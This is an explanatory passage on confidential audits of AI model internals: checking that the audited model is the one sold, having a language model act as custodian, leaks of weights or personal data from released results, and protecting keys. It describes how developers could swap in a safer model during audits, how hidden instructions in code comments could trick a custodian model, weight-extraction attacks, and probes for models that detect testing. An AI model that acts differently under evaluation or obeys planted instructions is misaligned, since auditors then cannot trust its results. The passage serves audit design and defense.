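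In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* said that confidential evaluations had to become significantly more efficient before they would be viable for frontier models. GLM-5.1 is larger than the invented model, and a slowdown of a third is acceptable for an audit that runs once. So speed no longer looks like a good reason to refuse an audit of this size.

### Checking that it was the right model

If a developer uploaded a safer model than the one it sells, every step of the audit would still work correctly, but the auditor would get accurate scores for the wrong model.

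A hash commitment solves part of this problem. Before the audit, the developer publishes a hash of its weights file, which can be as short as 64 characters even for a 500-gigabyte file. The enclave hashes the weights it receives and includes the result in its signed report, so the auditor can check it against the published hash. The developer can't reuse the hash for a different model, because it is computed from the file itself. With Bucknall and colleagues' arbitrary version IDs, the auditor would have to rely on the developer to attach each ID to the right file.

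A matching hash doesn't show that customers are using the same file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses "fairwashing", in which a company serves a biased model to users and substitutes an unbiased one during an audit. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, including compressing the weights, switching to a smaller model at busy times and shortening the model's reasoning. Compressed weights have a different hash, so the developer would have to publish a hash for every version it serves.

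#### Attestation and fingerprints

A developer could also serve its customers from enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a protocol in which an enclave runs the audit and publishes the signed result in a public registry, where users can check that the system they are talking to passed. A prototype ran on Amazon's cloud. The main obstacle is that the developer would have to change how it runs its whole business. Song also objects that this approach ties developers to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

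Fingerprints would disturb the developer's business less. The developer compresses some of the activations behind a public reply into a short fingerprint, and someone with the weights recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two. MATS, a research program that trains people in AI safety, lists Activation-DiFR, a method that detects whether a provider has compressed its weights to 4 bits, with an AUROC above 0.999 from just two output tokens.

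Song points out that customers can't make this check themselves, because they lack the weights, the hidden part of the prompt and the random seed used to pick tokens. But a custodian's enclave would already have the weights. If the developer supplied the rest, the enclave could check a random sample of public replies against the audited model. This seems to be the most practical way to connect an audit to the product on sale.

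#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to trust a chip maker or cloud operator. The developer commits to its weights once, then attaches to each reply a proof that anyone can check without having the weights.

A small example shows how someone can check a large calculation without repeating all of it. Suppose a layer has two rows of weights, (5, −2) and (1, 3), and a server claims that the input (2, 3) gives the outputs 4 and 11. The checker picks two random multipliers, 7 and 4, and uses them to combine the rows:

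7 × (5, −2) + 4 × (1, 3) = (39, −2)

Multiplying the combined row by the input gives 39 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 72. Combining the claimed outputs, 4 and 11, with the same multipliers, 7 and 4, gives 7 × 4 + 4 × 11 = 72, so the claim passes. If the server had claimed 4 and 12, the second sum would have been 76 and the claim would have failed. One random check can cover a layer with thousands of rows, and a false claim passes only by chance. Full proof systems repeat checks of this kind through the whole model and tie them to the committed weights, so the checker never has to see the rows.

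On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a system of this kind called FlashProve. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve can prove replies from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Solberg also reports that the proofs hide the weights and take up about 18.8 megabytes per request, and that one H100 proves about 111 tokens per second. Song puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what the model normally needs to read the same text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times.

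FlashProve needs far less computing time than older systems. Anchuri and colleagues mention one that needed about 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion weights, and they judged full proofs of large models infeasible. At FlashProve's speed, proving the 10 million tokens in the audit of test awareness would take one H100 about 25 hours. It would take about 51 hours if each 500-token prompt had to take up a whole 1,024-token block, the size for which Solberg gives the speed. A developer might reject that overhead for every reply to a customer, but it is reasonable for an audit.

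The harder problem is that FlashProve proves the computation of a slightly different model. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the system handles together. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve converts the model to whole numbers. In two sets of test passages, the converted model's most likely next token differed from the original's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. By default, FlashProve also proves only the single most likely next token, and it doesn't check the random choices software makes when picking less likely ones. An auditor who wanted proof of a probe's score would need an extension to FlashProve, which may not be difficult, because the proof already covers the model's layers and a probe adds only one small calculation.

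Solberg's own system, Sable, covers a whole reply, including the random choices. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights. At that price, 10 million tokens would cost about $156. But Sable's proofs leak some information, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. An audit that produced a separate proof for each of its 20,000 prompts would exceed that number, so for now Sable suits only open models.

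Checking a random sample of the calculation takes even less computation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the server commits to all of its activations. The checker then follows a random path from the output back to the input, confirming at each step that the activation matches its inputs and weights. The check takes milliseconds and reliably detected when the server had used a very different model. But it reveals the weights along the path, so it would have to run inside the custodian's enclave.

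Song's version hides the weights and leaves the developer's ordinary software unchanged. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that k random checks catch at least one error is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Ten checks catch an error 99.9 percent of the time when half of the calculation is wrong, but less than 10 percent of the time when 1 percent is wrong. Song's default settings are guaranteed to detect only large substitutions, and a provider could skip almost half of the work on every reply without failing. These settings would still catch a developer who swapped in a much smaller model, but they might miss a small change to one layer that affected the probe.

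For most audits, a hash and an enclave should be enough to show which model the custodian ran, with fingerprints to check public replies. Proofs would be more useful if the parties can't agree on a chip maker or cloud operator to trust, as might happen between rival governments.

### A language model as the custodian

An enclave can confirm that it is running an approved program, but someone still has to approve the program. In an open-ended audit, the custodian might have to review hundreds of programs, and the auditor might not want any outsider to read them.

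*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes giving this job to an open-source language model inside an enclave. The two parties first sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the instructions to the model, any ordinary code and the permitted outputs. In one example, a user uploads chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them is about work. The model checks that the company's question is within the agreed limits, then classifies the messages, and the enclave releases only the totals. In an audit of internals, the model could check whether each new probe program fits the plan without showing the program to the developer.

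A party could trick the model, for example by hiding instructions to it in a code comment. Because the model is open, an attacker can practice on an identical copy until an attack works. The proposal suggests that the enclave choose at random among several models, so that an attack would have to work on all of them. Each party could also add its own secret filter to detect such attacks.

The model will also make mistakes, so the proposal includes an appeal. If the model wrongly flags something, the party responsible can correct the part of the data that caused the error or propose a second question to resolve it. The appeal also runs inside the enclave, so neither side can use it to get extra information. An auditor whose harmless program the model had rejected could use the same process before going to a human mediator.

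The existing prototype is a demonstration in which anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. Nobody has tested it against a determined attacker. The post also acknowledges that a correct answer from the enclave doesn't show what the company does elsewhere, and recommends that human auditors return periodically to look for activity the system doesn't cover.

For now, a language model would be safer as an assistant to a human custodian, sorting routine requests from those that need careful review. The proposal's strongest protection is that ordinary code can limit the output of each run to a single bit, such as yes or no, so even a model under an attacker's control could reveal only one bit per run. The audit of test awareness asks for 20,000 scores, so its filter would have to let through far more than one bit.

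## What can be worked out from the released results

The enclave's filter can ensure that only 20,000 scores and the position of one layer leave the machine, but it cannot limit what the auditor infers from them. Hospitals have the same problem with coded records. Someone can combine a released file with other information and recover what the hospital tried to hide. Health researchers call this linkage.

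### Linkage in health data

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, a Massachusetts agency, released a database of claims covering 135,000 patients, with names and addresses removed. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge for $20 and looked for people who appeared in both files. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) explains that both files included date of birth, five-digit ZIP code and sex. These were enough to identify the discharge record of the state's governor, William Weld. Sweeney has estimated that the same three facts single out 87 percent of Americans, according to Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*.

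Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* describes an objection by the researcher Daniel Barth-Jones, who concluded that the voter list alone made the match only about two-thirds certain. He points out that voter lists usually miss about 30 percent of the people in an area, so another man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code could have lived in Cambridge without registering to vote.

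The Massachusetts file contained full birth dates and ZIP codes, which HIPAA's safe harbor method removes. HHS later commissioned a test of that method on 15,000 hospital admission records. According to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, the testers compared the records with a marketing database of 30,000 people and found 20 apparent matches. Only two were correct, which is 0.013 percent of the records. A real attacker would also have had trouble telling which two were correct.

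But the safe harbor method protects some datasets much better than others. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* describes an attack on data from an environmental health study. The attackers correctly named 8 of 32 participants from one community. The data gave only the year of each participant's birth, as the method allows, but also described their homes. The HHS testers had relied on demographic fields alone.

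El Emam and colleagues reviewed fourteen attacks on many kinds of data and found that the attacks re-identified 26 percent of records on average. But only two of the fourteen targeted data that met an existing de-identification standard, so the average mostly reflects poorly de-identified data. The reviewers consider the evidence too limited to judge how well de-identification works.

#### The New York taxi data

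In 2014 New York City released records of more than 173 million taxi trips in response to a freedom of information request. The city had hashed each driver's license number and each taxi's number. Pandurangan, a software engineer, saw an online comment about a driver who seemed to do an incredible amount of business. He recognized the driver's code as the hash of the character "0", so he knew that the entry was an error and which hash function the city had used.

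Only about 22 million license and taxi numbers were possible, so Pandurangan was able to compute the hash of every one in less than two minutes. With about ten rented computers, he decoded the whole dataset within an hour. The city could have prevented this by giving each driver a random number. HIPAA bans codes derived from personal information to stop the same kind of attack. According to Northeastern University's *Project 4*, the city now leaves the hashed numbers out of the published data and gives a broad zone instead of each exact pickup and dropoff point.

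#### UK Biobank in 2026

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* (Rocher and Morley) describes how researchers repeatedly uploaded this data by accident to GitHub, a website for sharing code. One file covered more than 400,000 participants. In March 2026 the Guardian identified one participant in the exposed data from two facts about her.

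UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied that the participant had given the newspaper those facts herself, and that he had no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. The attack did need private information, and the Guardian's test can't show how many outsiders have that kind of information about a participant. But relatives, employers and readers of social media often know two facts about someone's health.

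A month later, UK Biobank discovered participants' data for sale on a Chinese consumer website. It believes that nobody bought the data. By then most researchers had to work on UK Biobank's online platform. The rules forbade them to download participants' records, but the platform did not prevent it. In one case the data left through a registered researcher's account, according to the oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). UK Biobank suspended all access. It planned to strictly limit the size of exported files and check all exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*.

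### The size of a release

A custodian could easily copy the file-size limit. The table compares the sizes of some possible releases from the audit of test awareness with the model's 500-gigabyte weights file. The sizes are based on an assumed two bytes per activation and four per score.

| Release | Numbers | Size | Share of the weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC only | 1 | 4 bytes | 1 part in 125 billion |
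| One score per prompt | 20,000 | 80 KB | 1 part in 6.25 million |
| Activations at the last token of each prompt, one layer | 328 million | 655 MB | 0.13% |
| Activations at every token, one layer | 164 billion | 328 GB | 66% |

A size limit on the scores gives a very strong guarantee about how much they can reveal. However cleverly an auditor writes the program, 80 KB of scores can't hold more than 80 KB of information about the weights. A dishonest program that packed four one-byte weights into each score would get 80,000 of the 500 billion weights, so the auditor would have to repeat the audit 6.25 million times to get them all.

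The guarantee is much weaker for an audit that needs raw activations, because the limit has to be far higher. A release far smaller than the 328 GB in the last row could reveal part of the model exactly. The reason is that much of a model consists of linear maps, which multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. The two-weight unit from earlier is a tiny linear map. It turned the inputs 2 and 3 into 0.4, and it would turn the inputs 1 and 4 into −0.3. Someone who knew both results but not the weights, a and b, could write

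2a + 3b = 0.4
a + 4b = −0.3

The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, which are the weights.

A linear map with 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 268 million weights. Each pair of input and output lists supplies 16,384 equations, so 16,384 independent pairs determine every weight. About 33 prompts of 500 tokens would be enough, because the model produces one pair per token. The pairs would take up about 1.1 GB. If a custodian set the limit at 5 GB, or 1 percent of the weights file, an auditor could recover four such maps.

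Limiting the number of prompts would be no better by itself. The same 33 prompts would be enough to work out every map of this size that all the tokens pass through, if the auditor received the activations on both sides of each map. In practice an attacker would need more prompts, because the computer rounds its results and the activations for ordinary text are not fully independent. But even several times as many would be a small fraction of the 20,000 in this audit.

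A custodian has to consider which numbers to release as well as how many. The audit of test awareness releases only scores, each of which combines 16,384 activations into one number. It does not release the inputs or outputs of any linear map in the model, so its 20,000 scores are much safer to release than one might expect from their count alone.

### Recovering a layer from outputs alone

An attacker can sometimes learn a map's weights without seeing its inputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to the final layer of models that OpenAI was selling at the time. They used only the company's API, through which customers' software sends prompts and receives replies.

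The final layer is a linear map from the model's last hidden list to one output score per token in the vocabulary. Because the hidden list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores follow a pattern. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden list of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its scores are h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. Different prompts might give (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (6, 1, 7), but the third score is always the sum of the first two. An observer who notices this learns that the hidden list contains two numbers, and something about the weights that produce the third score.

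The same reasoning works for real models. The hidden list in Pythia 1.4B, an open model, is 2,048 numbers long, and this length is called the model's width. Carlini and colleagues could identify the width exactly after collecting slightly more than 2,048 complete sets of output scores. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of the official 768 because, they found, the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

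OpenAI did not give customers complete sets of scores. But its API showed the probabilities of the likeliest tokens and let customers raise or lower the odds of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues found that they could combine the two features to work out the missing scores. The attack was cheap:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
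| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the results. To protect the weights, the researchers did not recover the final layers of the two GPT-3.5 models, and at OpenAI's request they kept those models' widths secret. They then deleted the data they had collected. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

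The stolen layer is of limited use. Carlini and colleagues recovered it only up to an unknown transformation, because doubling one number in a model's hidden list and halving the weights that use it leaves the scores unchanged. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below, which are not linear. They thought that learning this layer had no immediate practical consequences, and were more concerned that anyone could get exact information about a commercial model's weights through an API at all.

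Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so a custodian should expect attackers to find such weaknesses independently. Researchers later found that other by-products of a model, such as Sable's proofs, can also leak its weights.

A custodian faces a version of the problem that OpenAI did not, because an auditor may receive output scores together with the activations that feed the final layer. The auditor would then have both the layer's inputs and its outputs, so the recovered weights would no longer be off by an unknown transformation. If the invented model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its final layer would contain about 1.6 billion weights, or 0.3 percent of the total, and an auditor could recover them from about 33 prompts.

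The usual access levels obscure this risk because they class output scores as shallower, and therefore safer, than activations. A complete set of this model's output scores for one token position would take up 400 KB, five times as much as all the probe scores together. Few audits need complete sets. For example, an auditor measuring how often a model begins a reply with a dangerous token needs only that token's probability, so the custodian could release that one number for each prompt.

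### Architecture and identity

A model's width is a single number, so no realistic limit on the size of the released results would keep it secret. Carlini and colleagues note that width often correlates with a model's total number of weights, which developers now rarely publish. They also cite earlier research in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. A custodian should therefore not let an auditor's software share a machine with the model outside the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* lists tools that mask a model's architecture as one of the next steps for enclave audits.

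Even the audit of test awareness reveals a little about the model. If the custodian reports that the probe worked best at layer 71, the auditor knows that the model has at least 71 layers. The custodian could instead report that the best layer was about three-quarters of the way through the model. The auditor would lose very little, because researchers who compare models of different depths usually need relative positions.

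Details of this kind could also reveal the identity of a model the custodian had given a code name. The attack on the taxi data worked because there were only 22 million numbers to try. Nobody can try every possible set of 500 billion weights, but perhaps only a few dozen models could be "model K", and an attacker could test each one. The width or number of layers might rule out most candidates before the attacker sent any prompts. A custodian that wanted to hide a model's name would have to hide its dimensions too.

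### Memorized training data

Language models can memorize passages from their training text, including personal information. If an audit releases such a passage, the person harmed may be a patient who has never heard of the developer, the auditor or the custodian.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* lists two kinds of test for this problem: membership inference, which checks whether a particular text was in the training data, and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training text from the model's outputs. Both are legitimate audits because they can show whether a developer's product exposes people's data, but an auditor who runs them successfully ends up with the exposed data.

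Output scores make membership inference easier. Suppose a model had trained on Bobby Jones's hospital chart by mistake. An auditor could give it the beginning of a sentence about his operation and look at the probability it assigns to each possible date. As with the taxis, there are few enough dates to check them all. If the model gave May 6, 1997, a probability of 40 percent and every other date far less than 1 percent, it had probably trained on the chart.

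A size limit does little to protect personal information. A name, a date and a diagnosis fit into about 100 bytes, so an 80 KB release could hold 800 such records. Probe scores are unlikely to reveal these details unless someone designs the program to extract them, but the model's written replies can contain them word for word. If an audit releases replies, the custodian should scan them for personal information first. The custodian's agreement should require this, because a custodian with duties only to the developer and the auditor would have little reason to check.

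### Copying a model's abilities

Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers on model theft distinguish between two aims. A thief who wants *fidelity* tries to build a copy that behaves identically on every input, while a thief who wants *accuracy* only needs a copy that does equally well on some kind of task. Accuracy doesn't require any of the original weights, because the thief can use distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

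If a model is already on sale, an audit adds little to this risk, because any customer can collect its answers. The risk is greater for an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, which customers can't query.

Releasing activations could make copying a model more efficient, because each prompt would then yield thousands of numbers to train the copy on. Companies already sell embeddings, which are similar, and *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) shows that attackers can steal embedding models through their APIs. By comparison, a model trained on the 20,000 scores from the test-awareness audit would at best learn to imitate the probe.

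In an audit of dangerous capabilities, the model's answers may be harmful even if nobody trains on them, for example if they explain how to make a weapon. The custodian could grade the answers inside the enclave and release only the success rate. But automatic graders make mistakes, so the auditor should be able to read a random sample of less hazardous answers to check the grading.

### Several auditors

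Two releases that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose one university studies the numbers that enter a linear map and another studies the numbers that come out, both using the same 33 prompts from a public benchmark. Neither can work out the map alone, but anyone who gets both sets of results can work out all 268 million of its weights.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Both universities might publish their data so that others can check their work, as UK Biobank's researchers were following journals' rules when they shared their code. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also warns that evaluators who work for several companies might inadvertently carry what they learn from one to another.

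Developers often produce a new version of a model by training the old one a little more, which may leave most of the weights nearly unchanged. Results from an audit of last year's version could then help someone reconstruct this year's. A custodian that started counting released results from zero at each new version would therefore underestimate the risk.

### What each defense costs the audit

A custodian can choose among several defenses, and most audits would need more than one.

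| Defense | Main benefit | Cost to the audit | Use in the audit of test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | Removes most of the detail | The auditor can't look for other explanations | Not needed if 20,000 scores are acceptable |
| Rounding and noise | Hides fine detail in each number | Too much noise hides real effects | Round each score to one byte |
| Query budget | Limits what an auditor can learn step by step | Exploratory work may end too early | 20,000 prompts, with 2,000 more for follow-up |
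| Review of outputs | Catches names, text and unexpected files | Delay, and work for trained staff | Review the program, then check the format of the results |
| Shared ledger | Catches dangerous combinations | Reveals something about each auditor's work | Record the model version, layer and type of result |

#### Summaries

The custodian could release only the AUROC, but then the auditor couldn't check for other explanations. Even summaries can reveal individual scores when they overlap. Suppose the average score of 100 prompts is 2.50 and the average of the same prompts without the last one is 2.51. The totals are 250 and 248.49, so the last prompt scored 1.51, even though the custodian released only averages. The custodian could prevent this by refusing to summarize two sets of prompts that differ by only a few.

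Washington State's rules for sharing hospital data are a useful model for deciding who gets more than a summary. After *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* matched 35 of 81 newspaper stories to patients in the data, the state created three levels of access. Anyone can download summary tables, anyone who pays $50 and signs a data-use agreement can get a redacted file, and only applicants who pass a review can get all the fields. Similarly, an auditor could publish the AUROC and share the 20,000 scores only with other researchers who sign an agreement, so they can check the result.

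#### Noise and differential privacy

Data holders can add random noise to their results, and differential privacy is the standard way to define how much protection this gives. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr means probability, and a smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, and including Bobby Jones's record can make any result at most 10.5 percent more likely, so someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about him, whatever else they know. The protection weakens predictably as more results are released. Ten such results have a combined ε of at most 1, so a hospital can set a limit on the total and stop releasing results when researchers reach it.

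The definition suits a dataset of many people because researchers want to know about the group and the hospital wants to protect each member. A model's weights have no such division between what to study and what to protect. If we treat each weight as one record, an auditor would learn little about any single weight, but a thief wants all of them. The values of ε add up across records, so with 500 billion weights and a very strict ε of 0.001 for each, the total would be 500 million, which provides no protection.

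The other option is to treat the whole model as one record. The results would then have to be almost equally likely whichever model the custodian ran, so auditors couldn't learn anything about the model from them. Differential privacy is better suited to protecting data about people. Developers can use it in training to limit what a model memorizes about any person, and a custodian could use it when an audit's prompts contain patients' records.

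Noise without the formal guarantee can also make the weights harder to recover. Carlini and colleagues suggest it as a defense against their attack but warn that it can make a model less useful. Its effect on an audit depends on how much is added. Suppose the probe's scores for each kind of prompt follow a bell curve and the true AUROC is 0.75. Noise a third as wide as the curve would lower the AUROC to about 0.74. Noise as wide as the curve would lower it to about 0.68, below the auditor's threshold of 0.70, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model has no clear internal sign of being tested. The custodian should tell the auditor how much noise it adds so that the auditor can correct for it.

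An auditor can also reduce the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. A hundred repetitions would cut it to a tenth. The custodian can prevent this by returning the same noisy answer each time, but the auditor could get around that by slightly rewording the prompt.

Rounding is simpler and seems better suited to this audit. If the custodian rounded each score to one of 256 levels, the release would shrink from 80 KB to 20 KB and the AUROC would barely change. A program designed to leak weights could then release at most 20,000 of them, at one byte each.

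#### Query budgets

Carlini and colleagues discuss limiting the number of queries but see several difficulties for a public API. An attacker can open many accounts, so the company would have to track queries across all its customers, which threatens their privacy. The limit also can't depend on the model's width, because it would then reveal the width.

The first difficulty matters less to a custodian, which has few auditors and knows who they are. It could avoid the second by applying the same limit to every model, such as 5,000 complete sets of output scores. That is too few to reveal the invented model's width of 16,384, but it would not protect a model with a width of 4,096.

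A budget should account for how many numbers are released and what kind they are. If it counted only prompts, the audit of test awareness would look more dangerous than an audit that sends 33 prompts and takes away the activations around every linear map. Budgets restrict open-ended audits most, because the auditor doesn't know at the start which questions will matter. The custodian could allow unlimited practice on a public model and reserve the budget for the real one. It could also grant extra queries when the auditor shows what the first ones found.

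#### Review of outputs

Some health platforms have people check every result before it is released. On OpenSAFELY, a British platform for analyzing health records, researchers must first reduce their data to aggregate results and apply disclosure controls. According to OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs*, only team members trained in output checking can then release the files.

A model custodian should have such checks working before it accepts its first auditor, because adding them later is disruptive, as UK Biobank found. UK Biobank closed its platform in April 2026 and planned to reopen it in stages from September, according to its *UKB-RAP*. At first, researchers would not be able to download any results. UK Biobank would then introduce manual checks with limited capacity, and it hoped to have an automated system by early 2027. It extended every project by six months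 to make up for the lost time.

Human reviewers would also find model results harder to check than health results. They can recognize a name or a table cell that describes only one patient, but a list of scores with weights hidden in it looks much like any other list of scores. The custodian should therefore put most of its effort into reviewing the auditor's program. It could also run the program on an open model, whose weights it can inspect, and test whether the results contain copies of those weights. A program could pass this test and still behave differently on the real model, so the test can't replace the review.

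#### A shared ledger

Custodians need a shared record of past releases to catch dangerous combinations. For each release, the record could list the model version, the layers, the type and quantity of results, and the prompts the auditor used. In the earlier example, the second university's custodian would see, before approving the request, that someone already had the other side of the same map for the same prompts. It could then ask the university to use different prompts or accept summaries.

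Auditors might object to listing their prompts in the ledger because they want to hide them from developers. The ledger could store hashes of the prompts instead, but storing ordinary hashes would repeat New York's mistake, because anyone could hash the prompts in a public benchmark and look for matches. A keyed hash would prevent this if the custodians shared the key among themselves and kept it from developers and auditors. A reworded prompt would still have a different hash, so custodians would also have to compare the layers and types of results.

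Developers would also have to list any token probabilities or embeddings that their public APIs give to customers, and any direct access they have given other evaluators without using a custodian. A ledger that left out those releases would make each new request look safer than it was.

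## Protecting the custodian's key

Filters, budgets and ledgers limit what an attacker can learn from an audit's results. They don't protect against someone who steals both the decryption key and the encrypted weights, because that person can decrypt the complete model.

### What a thief gains

A thief who stole CHOP's linking key would get the four patients' names, record numbers, birth dates and dates of surgery. This would be a serious breach, since it would show that Bobby Jones had an operation on May 6, 1997. But the thief would still need the researcher's file to learn his diagnosis. A stolen decryption key reveals even less by itself, because it is only a short random number. Having both halves makes a much bigger difference for a model:

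| What the thief has | Hospital | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Key only | Names and dates, without diagnoses | A random number |
| Data only | Ages and diagnoses, without names | A file that nobody can run |
| Both | Four patients' named records | A working copy of the model |
| What a new key does afterward | Protects later releases | Protects later versions of the model |

In both cases, a new key does not protect the copy the thief already has. The custodian should therefore make sure that no single break-in yields both a copy and its key. For example, a cloud company could store the encrypted weights while the custodian keeps the key. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of a break-in each year, both would be broken into in the same year about once in 2,500 years.

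But the two thefts can happen years apart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that attackers may steal encrypted weights and store them until they can decrypt them, for example by stealing the key or using a quantum computer. A custodian should therefore treat the loss of an encrypted file as an emergency even if the key seems safe.

A custodian that serves several developers is also a more attractive target than any one of them. Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing their weights. If these risks are independent, the chance that all five lose them in the same year is about 3 in a billion. If one custodian's systems give access to all five models, a single break-in is enough to lose them all. The chance of that break-in could well exceed 2 percent a year, because attackers will work harder for five models than for one.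 It also adds to the developers' existing risks, since they keep their own copies.

### Three thefts from trusted holders

#### RSA, 2011

RSA, a security company, made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new number about once a minute. An employee logging in from home types the number, and a server checks it by computing the same number from a secret seed. In March 2011 attackers got into RSA with a phishing email that exploited a flaw in Adobe software, according to eWEEK's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. RSA detected the attack in progress and warned its customers, but declined to say exactly what the attackers had taken.

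Ullrich (2011), in *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens*, inferred that the attackers had taken enough data to predict the numbers on particular tokens, and perhaps also the record of which company or user had each token. That record would work like a linking key, because a thief who can predict a token's numbers also needs to know whose account they open.

On June 2, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Customers had to replace their tokens because, as Schneier had pointed out in *RSA Security, Inc Hacked*, the tokens had no upgrade path. Lockheed replaced 45,000 of them. Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* quotes a critic who said RSA had told its customers too little for them to protect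 themselves.

#### Microsoft, 2023

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read government email. Microsoft used the key to sign the digital passes that show a user has logged in. With the key and a flaw in how Microsoft checked the passes, the group could get into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to China and reports that it broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations, as well as more than 500 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

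The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft, because its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access, using logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft canceled the key nine days later. It investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key, but nine months after the discovery it still didn't know.

The key was seven years old. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic system to take over. Google has linked Storm-0558 to the group behind the RSA theft, so some of the same attackers may have targeted two holders of valuable keys, twelve years apart.

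#### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims between US hospitals and insurers, so it has records on patients who have mostly never heard of it. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access system that didn't require a second proof of identity, as the head of Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, later told Congress. They spent nine days inside and copied data before locking the company's computers with ransomware, which is when staff noticed the intrusion. The breach affected about 193 million people. UnitedHealth paid a ransom, but a second criminal group then claimed to have the data.

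Canceling the stolen key ended Storm-0558's forged logins, and replacing RSA's tokens made the stolen seeds useless. UnitedHealth had no comparable remedy for the records criminals had copied, and a developer would have none if a thief decrypted its model.

### The case against central key stores

*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known argument against storing many keys in one place. It was a response to American and British officials who wanted a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages and phones. Under one such scheme, key escrow, a trusted party keeps copies of the keys and hands them over in response to a warrant.

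Abelson and colleagues object that anyone who breaks into the store of escrowed keys can read everything those keys decrypt. Engineers usually protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several people, but police want access too quickly for either. Escrow would also undo a recent improvement called forward secrecy, in which software uses a new key for each exchange and then destroys it. A thief who breaks into such a system can't read old messages, but an escrowed key can decrypt them for as long as it exists.

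"Keys Under Doormats" also argues that giving police access would make software more complicated and therefore less secure, and that the access would be hard to test because police would mostly use it in secret. In 2004 and 2005, unknown eavesdroppers used the official wiretapping feature of a Greek phone network to listen to about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. When the US National Security Agency tested telephone switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in every one.

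The first objection clearly applies to a custodian with several developers' keys. The others are weaker, because audits differ from police investigations:

- *Speed.* An audit can wait a few days, so the custodian can keep its keys offline and split them.
- *Old data.* The custodian can use a new key for each audit and destroy it afterward.
- *Scale and secrecy.* Abelson and colleagues were worried about hundreds of thousands of software developers adding secret access. A custodian would serve perhaps a dozen companies, all of which know about the arrangement and can test it.

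The objection about speed would become almost as strong as before if auditors wanted to query a model continuously, as the highest assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* require. The key or the decrypted weights would then have to stay online all year. A custodian is easier to defend if it runs short audits and shuts everything down between them.

### Ways to protect a key

#### Hardware key stores

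A hardware security module is a sealed device that uses a key on request without releasing it. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends these devices where practical. They make a key very hard to steal, but an attacker may still be able to get permission to use it.

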